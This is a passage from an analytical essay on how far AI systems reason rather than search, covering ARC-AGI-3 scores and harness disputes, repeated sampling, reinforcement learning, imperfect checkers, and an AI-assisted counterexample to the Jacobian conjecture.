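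In the next year's contest, scores were much higher and each solution cost less. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. A system described by Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. In this system, several agents write and test programs separately, and another component then inspects and revises their answers. The system ran for 12 hours on four graphics cards, or 12 minutes of one card's time for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. If a card costs a dollar an hour, each solved puzzle would cost about 23 cents.

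### Practising on generated puzzles

A test with hidden puzzles can still lose its value if a developer can produce millions of similar ones. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, keeps the solutions that a checker accepts, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. After enough rounds, a hidden puzzle may differ very little from one the model has practised.

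Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with the first two versions, although they can't tell if anyone intended it or how much it raised the scores. One clue is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own colour code in its reasoning, writing "Target is Green (3)" and matching 6 with magenta. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, so the model had clearly seen a lot of ARC material in training. That doesn't show that it had practised on generated puzzles, but the winner of the 2025 contest relied heavily on them.

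The number of candidates a system tries during a test can understate how much it relied on search, because some of the search may have happened in training. Suppose a developer has a model attempt 10 million generated puzzles 100 times each, and trains it on what worked. If the model then needs only one attempt per test puzzle, a count taken during the test leaves out the billion attempts that came before.

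Those attempts may have taught the model something useful, as practice does for a chess player. Chollet's definition counts the practice against the system only on puzzles that the practice helps it solve. The two explanations predict different results on puzzles of a new type. If the model learned only a large set of ARC-like rules, its score should fall sharply.

The foundation concluded that hidden puzzles have to be quite different from public ones. For ARC-AGI-3 it published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. To check that two games differ, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar.

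### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In its prompt, the foundation tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

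Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. A player might learn on the first level that a key rotates a block, then need to use that key on the fourth to open a path. The player therefore has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and then plan.

The designers used random play to find levels that someone could win by luck. Their software mapped the positions that a player could reach and estimated how often random moves would win. The limit was one win in 10,000 attempts. (Opening levels serve as tutorials and can be easier. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.)

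This limit makes a win unlikely in one random attempt, but not in many. By the formula for pass@k, 10,000 random attempts at a level right on the limit would have a 63% chance of producing at least one win. Search had done fairly well in a preview contest in 2025, where the top two entries both tried as many moves as they could to hit on a winning combination. The winner, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the positions it had seen.

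So the score also depends on the number of moves. For each level that a system completes, it is

level score = (human moves ÷ system's moves)²

If people take 10 moves to finish a level and a system takes 100, the system scores 1% on that level. The human figure comes from ten members of the public playing the game for the first time. The foundation uses the median number of moves among those who finished the level. The standard was tougher at launch, when the foundation used the second-best of the ten, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

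Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a system clears levels 1 to 4 but takes twice as many moves as the human baseline on each. Every cleared level scores (1/2)² = 0.25, so the game scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 ÷ 15 = 16.7%

Without the squaring it would score 33.3%. Finishing the same four levels at human pace would score 66.7%. A system can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the human baseline, but the extra credit can't make up for a level it never finishes.

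The formula gives random play a score close to zero. If people finish a level in 20 moves, and a random player needs 10,000 attempts of 20 moves each, the player scores one part in 100 million on that level. In practice, the foundation saves money by stopping a system once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline. A system that finishes just before the cut-off gets 4%.

People don't all score 100% on this scale either. When the foundation says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48%.

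### From under 1% to 100%

No model reached 1% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still found scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. The official results then rose very quickly:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | not reported |
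| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | not reported |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The provider's harness uses the features a company has built to manage its own model's memory. The November scores come from Faisal, who also gives 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

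ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people on each level. In the provider's harness and at the highest reasoning effort, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

### The dispute over harnesses

The gap between the last two columns of the table comes mostly from how much the model could remember. OpenAI said in July that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

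OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, letting the model keep its reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Neither setting was made for ARC, and OpenAI uses both in its own products.

Chollet accepted much of this. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings "that are available to all API users", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It still considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies, and thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with it.

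Reports about the dispute often compared scores that were not comparable. Sol's 7.8% is for the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones, so The Decoder's comparison of 7.8% with 38.3% exaggerates the effect of the two settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out a similar error in coverage of Astra, including TNW's own. Many articles compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

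The foundation originally worried that a harness might contain its designers' solutions. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tested those harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University, which lets a model run code to look through its own past moves, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

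The example shows that the harness's benefits were uneven, but not that they were limited to games its designers knew. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked on, and the harness transferred almost perfectly to one and not at all to the other.

Later results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from general tools. In the mid-2026 round of the contest, the leading team, Tufa Labs, had a small open model play by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when left to improvise. Claude Opus 5's official score is 30.16%, but the Strands Agents team, which develops an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% with its own harness.

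The most telling fact for the dispute about search is that the provider's harness, which did better, used 49% fewer tokens than the standard one on the cases that Astra solved in both. If it had worked by letting the model try more things, we would expect it to use more tokens. The low score in the standard harness also doesn't show a lack of understanding in any ordinary sense, because a person who forgot every thought after every move would do badly too.

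### Search that costs no moves

The foundation counts a move only when it affects the game, so reasoning, tool calls and simulations are not included. The count penalizes brute force only inside the game, though *ARC-AGI-3* presents it simply as a penalty on brute force.

Suppose a maze level has 2,000 possible positions and the player has already worked out what every key does. The player can write a program that reproduces the maze and explores every position to find the shortest route. If that route takes 20 moves, the same as the human baseline, the player scores 100% on the level. A player who saw the route at a glance and followed it would get the same score.

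Some of the best systems work like this. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have models write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models. Part of that score comes from selection, because when the first model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the second and kept the better score. The benchmark itself therefore served as a checker. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model also built search programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements.

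Search can also help find the rules. A system could write 8,000 guesses at how a game works and discard any that fail to reproduce the moves made so far. This is Greenblatt's method with past moves in place of worked examples, and it would use no additional moves.

A system can't learn what an unfamiliar key does without pressing it, and every press counts as a move. The number of moves therefore roughly measures experience, as Chollet's 2019 definition uses the term. A high score shows that a system learned a new game from few observations, but not how much computing it did between them, so it doesn't resolve the objection that a machine considers too many candidates.

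In ARC Prize's tests with the provider's harness, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort and 96.7% with reasoning switched off, so long chains of hidden reasoning between moves were not essential. The model may still have searched, because it could work things out in its visible replies, and the network may do some searching before it produces a word. The run without reasoning cost more, at $23,457 compared with $17,332 for the highest effort, perhaps because a model that thinks less takes more moves.

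The pattern of moves is more informative than the average score. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even on games they could solve. It says this is still true of brute-force methods but not of the leading models. Those models tend either to miss how a game works or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people.

A system that found solutions by chance would have widely varying results. If each attempt at a level had a 1% chance of success, the system would succeed within ten attempts about a tenth of the time and need more than 229 attempts another tenth of the time. It would rarely beat an experienced player on one level, let alone on level after level. Chance can't plausibly explain how Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Any searching it did must have taken place within a model that predicted the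 game well.

Astra's notes are more direct evidence of such a model. They track objects, positions and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game, with entries like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In the maze game it also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. If those predictions were usually right on positions it hadn't yet seen, the system had an internal model of the game in the sense that matters here, even if part of the model was in a file rather than in the network. Checking those predictions would test understanding better than the score does, and anyone with the recordings could do it.

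### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove it. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. Its main reservation is that the games are small and closed. Unlike in much of ordinary life, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is always a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it.

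A more specific worry is that Astra may have practised on similar games. The foundation tries to keep systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard, whether they used a custom harness or trained on generated games. It can inspect a harness but has no comparable way to check training data, and it does not report whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games. If OpenAI did, Astra may have needed few moves partly because it had already played many similar games. This is less likely to explain the whole result, because the hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones. The foundation could check this better by writing games based on quite different principles after a model's training had ended.

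In December 2025, ARC Prize held that AI reasoning worked only where a model had enough knowledge of the subject and could get reliable feedback, and that people's reasoning did not depend on knowledge in this way. Astra's score means that models can now reason well about games they know little about, or that developers can now supply the relevant knowledge even for a test carefully designed to prevent it, or both. If developers can do this, they can probably do the same for many other subjects that someone is willing to pay to prepare for.

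The benchmark can also still measure costs, even though the best models can no longer improve their scores on it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its price, on the grounds that solving a problem intelligently means using few resources. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human participants were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. So Astra used fewer moves than people but cost about 20 times as much. If the human cost included only the electricity a brain would use, about 0.07 cents per game, that ratio would be thousands of times larger.

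The financial gap is already closing. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model, using one graphics card for nine hours. It tries short sequences of moves to test its ideas about the rules, and keeps files of what it has confirmed and ruled out. If the card cost $2 an hour, the run cost $18, about a thousandth of the price of Astra's run less than three months earlier. The comparison favours Frieder's system because Frieder built it for this contest, and its score is well below Astra's best. But nobody could have measured such a fall in price on a test that only the most expensive models could pass, or that none could.

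The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. It will be harder to score than the three earlier versions, whose designers knew in advance what counted as a solution. To test for ideas that are new even to them, the designers will need a way to recognise a good idea they didn't already have, much as mathematicians can use a proof checker to verify a new proof.

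## What repeated sampling adds, and why it needs a checker

A model that solves a problem on its thousandth independent try has learned nothing from the 999 failures. The extra tries gave it more chances to produce an answer it already had some chance of producing, and a checker then picked that answer out. Because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, enough tries would in principle produce any answer. The practical question is which problems a model can solve in a number of tries that someone could afford.

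### Why success rises with the logarithm of tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on five sets of problems. Two contained mathematics word problems, one contained theorems to prove in Lean, and one contained programming contest problems. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem, but only 250 for SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange with tools.

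On SWE-bench Lite, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repetition could also be cheap. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. But repetition didn't help Pythia, a family of older models that had probably been trained on little code, which solved none of the contest problems even after 10,000 tries.

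These models are obsolete, but the shape of their results is still important. The share of problems solved often rose in nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries. For a single problem, the formula for pass@k gives something more like a step, which is close to zero until the number of tries approaches 1/p and close to 100% soon afterwards. The straight line, like the one in Greenblatt's ARC scores, comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, which a model solves once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries:

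| Tries | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 91% |

Every tenfold increase in tries adds about 24 points because the model can then solve one more group of problems. The curve therefore reflects how hard the benchmark's problems are for that model, and it levels off once the only problems left are practically impossible for it. A smooth rise is a poor reason to expect that more tries will solve a particular unsolved problem.

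### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers can also use the results of repeated sampling to change the model. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts each training problem several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (its mark − the group's average mark) ÷ the group's standard deviation

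If one of eight attempts is right, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of one in 10,000, all eight attempts would fail more than 99.9% of the time.

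We would therefore expect such training to improve mainly what the model could already sometimes do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving trained models and their base models the same large number of tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

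Training can raise a model's average success rate on one try but reduce the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero. The average on one try rises from 5.5% to 45%. With a thousand tries at each problem, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

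ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) seemed to be a counterexample. Liu and colleagues continued the training for much longer, took steps to keep the model's answers varied, and reported that it could solve problems that the base model could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then compared the models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*, with at least 1,024 tries each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model did solve. On one graph-colouring task, a version of ProRL raised success on a single try from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 tries. ProRL did keep its lead on three kinds of puzzle, including a one-dimensional version of ARC.

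Some of those gains and losses must be due to chance. If both models have a success rate of 1/n on a question and get n tries each, there is a 23% chance that only the first will solve it and a 23% chance that only the second will. But such chance differences should produce about as many gains as losses, so they can't explain a split of 48 to 175.

### What success after many tries can prove

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Many of these studies use AIME, an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed a random number in that range each time would solve 23% of the problems within 256 tries and 99.97% within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that with 8,192 tries on the 2024 contest, the base model scored 93.3% and the first version of ProRL scored 83.3%, both worse than random guessing would. The comparison can't show which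 model reasons better, and the base model may have won partly because its guesses were more varied.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On a problem set easier than AIME, the base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. So guessing doesn't explain the whole result, although the hand checks covered few questions.

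Failure proves even less, because a model that fails k times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 3/k. A model with that rate would fail all k tries about 5% of the time. For example, a model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still solve it once in a hundred tries on average.

This weakens some of the evidence that training adds ability. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained on agent tasks did better with two attempts than its base model with 16, and concludes that the training went beyond what the base model knew. But failing 16 times is compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found gains at 32 attempts, which is also too few to show that the base model couldn't have solved the problems.

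### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The pattern that Yue and colleagues found still appears. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a base model, its trained version and a hybrid of the two on 120 AIME problems. The base model writes most of the hybrid's answers, but the hybrid uses the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever it differs from the base model's.

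| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead had disappeared by 256 tries. About 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the trained model, but in the main experiment the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's advantage on a single try. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" at set places cut its score by more than half. The training seems to have taught the model when certain steps are useful, not just how to write in a different style. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the base model could never have found the same solutions.

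The strongest evidence of new ability comes from training that includes outside help. Cai and colleagues first used 256 tries to find problems at the edge of a model's reach. They then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, followed by reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models, this raised the average score at 256 tries by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the base models had failed, the new models solved 226. (They also failed 38 that the base models had solved.)

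This is less of a refutation than it appears, because it involved a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger model's solutions can add ability. Detailed feedback may add ability too. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), if rewards are correct and frequent enough, as when a partly right answer earns partial credit, training can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) objects that reports of new ability usually rely on restrictive designs that steer the model towards known solutions.

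These positions are closer than they sound. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, a base model given 64 tries solved all 29 of the problems that training had apparently taught it to solve. To go much further, training usually needs something to provide the first success, such as a worked solution or partial credit. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is a weak guide to how the leading companies' much larger models got their abilities.

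I also think making success more frequent matters more than "merely" suggests, because success rates multiply over a long problem that nothing can check until the end. If a problem has five steps, each as hard as that graph-colouring task, a 12% success rate per step means solving the whole problem once in 40,000 tries, while a 96% rate means solving it 82% of the time. Training that only makes a model more reliable on short problems it could already solve can therefore extend what it can do on long ones. Some of the studies that *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) surveys find something similar, with models picking up basic skills from examples and then learning to combine them through reinforcement learning.

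The checker's marks also matter for this training. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared it with training that makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, whether or not they are right. Training without the marks gave only limited gains.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. Out of a million, it accepts 10,000 right and 9,900 wrong. More tries make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

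In general, if p is the share of answers that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

Harder problems make this worse. If only one answer in 1,000 is right, the same checker accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. For 95% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could pass no more than about one in 19,000 wrong answers. A proof checker like Lean can meet that standard, but a few unit tests often can't.

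Without a reliable checker, repeated sampling loses much of its benefit. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each problem in one of their mathematics sets, and for 98.4% of the problems at least one final answer was right. But when they chose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, they got at most 41.4% right. That figure rose by less than a percentage point between 100 tries and 10,000. A majority vote can't pick out a right answer that appears once in a thousand tries if the same wrong answer appears more often.

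In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied checkers that are good but imperfect. They used two collections of simple programming tasks, each available with a few tests per task or with many more. Models could keep trying until a program passed the short set of tests, and the researchers then used the long set to check whether it worked. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the short tests because they contained only whole numbers.

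Weaker models wrote more of these false successes, which limits how much they can gain from repeated sampling. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs really work, and a strong model gets 90% right on its first try, the weak model can't match the strong one however many times it tries. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well, but they also found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

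They also asked how many tries are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When a false success did four times as much harm as a real success did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. Programs for the easy tasks pass early, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

This also casts some doubt on Brown and colleagues' software result. The same tests identified successful attempts and determined the score, so any false successes would have counted as fixes. The 56% is best read as an upper limit on the share of faults the system actually fixed.

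### Selecting too hard

Many checkers give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that choosing from more answers can eventually make the result worse. They treated one model's scores as the true standard, trained other models on its judgements, and used those imperfect copies to select answers. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, quality by the true standard first rose and then stalled or fell.

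The fall happens if some bad answers get very high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but scores higher than any good answer. Ten tries will include such an answer only about 1% of the time, so the top-scoring answer will usually be a good one. With 10,000 tries, at least one useless answer will almost certainly appear and be chosen.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with up to 8,192 answers per question. They measured the strength of selection from n answers as

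ln n − (n − 1)/n

Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this measure from 1.4 to 5.9. At first, true quality improves only with the square root of the measure, so a hundred times as many answers roughly doubles the improvement, even before any decline in quality.

Training a checker on more data delays the decline, but the best achievable quality rises slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained checkers on between 600 and 300,000 judgements from a large model. The best true quality achievable with each checker grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of judgements. By that law alone, this 500-fold increase in judgements would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the number of answers worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of judgements, so a larger search needs a checker trained on more data, unless the checker is exact.

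### Right once or right every time

When nobody checks a system's answers, a stricter measure that requires all k tries to be right is a better guide than pass@k. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each made up of an original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

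The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from about 8 to 80 points.

A model that scores 97% on one try might always fail the same 3% of questions, or it might fail each question 3% of the time. In the first case, it would still score 97% with four tries at each question, whether it needed one correct answer or four. In the second, it would score almost 100% if one correct answer was enough, and 89% if all four had to be correct. The leading models look much more like the second case. They have the abilities these questions require but don't always use them successfully.

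The exam probably understates how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because its designers kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the failures don't show that the models are weak at every kind of reasoning. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

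Of these measures, pass@k at very large k has the least to do with general reasoning, since even random guessing can score well on it. It is a better measure of what a model and an exact checker can do together, and people who count any solution to an unfamiliar problem as reasoning can fairly credit the pair with reasoning. Repeating the same question tests reliability, which differs from reasoning ability because people who understand arithmetic still make mistakes and a lookup table makes none despite understanding nothing.

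Variants are more revealing, because a system that has found the rule behind a problem should be able to reuse it when the details change. The exam uses variants only for easy questions, but they would also work for hard ones that a system solved by search. A tester could show a model a solution it had found after a thousand tries, then count how many tries it needs on a close variant. The search would have found a method the model can use if that number fell to two or three, but only an answer if it stayed near a thousand.

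## Open mathematical problems solved with large amounts of search

AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026, including some famous ones. A high benchmark score may only mean that a system has practised on similar questions with known answers. The solution to an open problem isn't available to practise on, and a proof checker can determine whether a proposed solution is correct. So if any results can show that search is more than trial and error, these should.

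People who argue about these results often confuse three separate questions: whether the search was guided, whether the system understood why its answer is right, and whether people can learn anything from that answer. For example, a blind search could find a fact that teaches mathematicians a great deal, and a system that understands a problem deeply could write a proof that nobody can follow.

### A counterexample short enough for a social media post

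On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5 after his friend Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem.

The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near a given point. If it is zero, the map flattens space there. Otherwise, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone everywhere by another polynomial map. A counterexample therefore needs a constant, non-zero determinant and two inputs that give the same output.

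Alpöge's map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these inputs, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first number in the output is then

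(−1/8 × 13/2) + (9/4 × 1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Anyone who remembers school algebra can do the rest in a few minutes. The determinant takes longer by hand, but software can work it out at once. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says someone had checked the result in the proof checker Lean before he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it separately in another proof checker, Isabelle, and confirmed that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

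### Could blind search have found it?

In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg takes the result mostly as a sign that there are "a lot of polynomials", too many for people to check alone. On that reading, the AI's advantage was that it could keep searching for longer than people would. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes him as saying the result was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, though he still thought it a significant achievement.

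Searching for longer would not have been enough on its own to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because such a map has to meet far more conditions than it has coefficients to adjust. Tao (2026) counts the conditions in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map has degree seven, meaning that its highest-degree terms multiply seven variables together, counting repeats. The Jacobian determinant of a map of that degree can have 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero for the determinant to be constant, which makes 1,329 conditions. (Some copies of the post give 1,299 by mistake.) The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each with at most 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust.

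This count shows that random coefficients will almost never meet the conditions, but it does not show that solutions are rare. The map that adds y⁷ to x and leaves y and z unchanged meets all 1,329 conditions, and so do infinitely many others like it. These maps are not counterexamples, because they are invertible.

The count also changes completely once someone has the right idea. Alpöge's map has a symmetry: if you double x, halve y and quarter z, the first output falls to a quarter, the second halves and the third doubles. A searcher who considered only maps with this symmetry would have a much smaller problem:

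| Maps considered | Coefficients to choose | Conditions | Candidates with whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of degree seven or less | 360 | 1,329 | about 10^503 |
| Only those with the symmetry | 26 | 36 | about 10^36 |

No computer could try 10^36 maps one by one, but 26 unknowns are few enough to tackle with algebra. Most of the work of finding the map is therefore deciding where to look. If Fable did try many polynomials, they must have come from a tiny, well-chosen fraction of the possibilities.

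### The structure behind the map

When Roytburg's article appeared two days after Alpöge's announcement, Mathew said that one could check the counterexample but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story". Part of that story already existed. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang had posted a geometric explanation, also found using AI, one day after the announcement.

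On his blog, What's new, Tao turned this into an explanation that needs little more than the multiplication of polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. Going backwards is ambiguous, because (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) could have come from any of three pairs:

- t − 1 and (t − 2)(t − 3)
- t − 2 and (t − 1)(t − 3)
- t − 3 and (t − 1)(t − 2)

So multiplication sends three different inputs to one output. But if you know that the linear factor was t − 1 and the cubic then changes very slightly, its roots barely move, so the new linear factor must be the one whose root is still close to 1. As long as the two factors share no root, and some rule fixes how to divide any constant between them, you can undo the multiplication near any given pair of factors, but not for all pairs at once.

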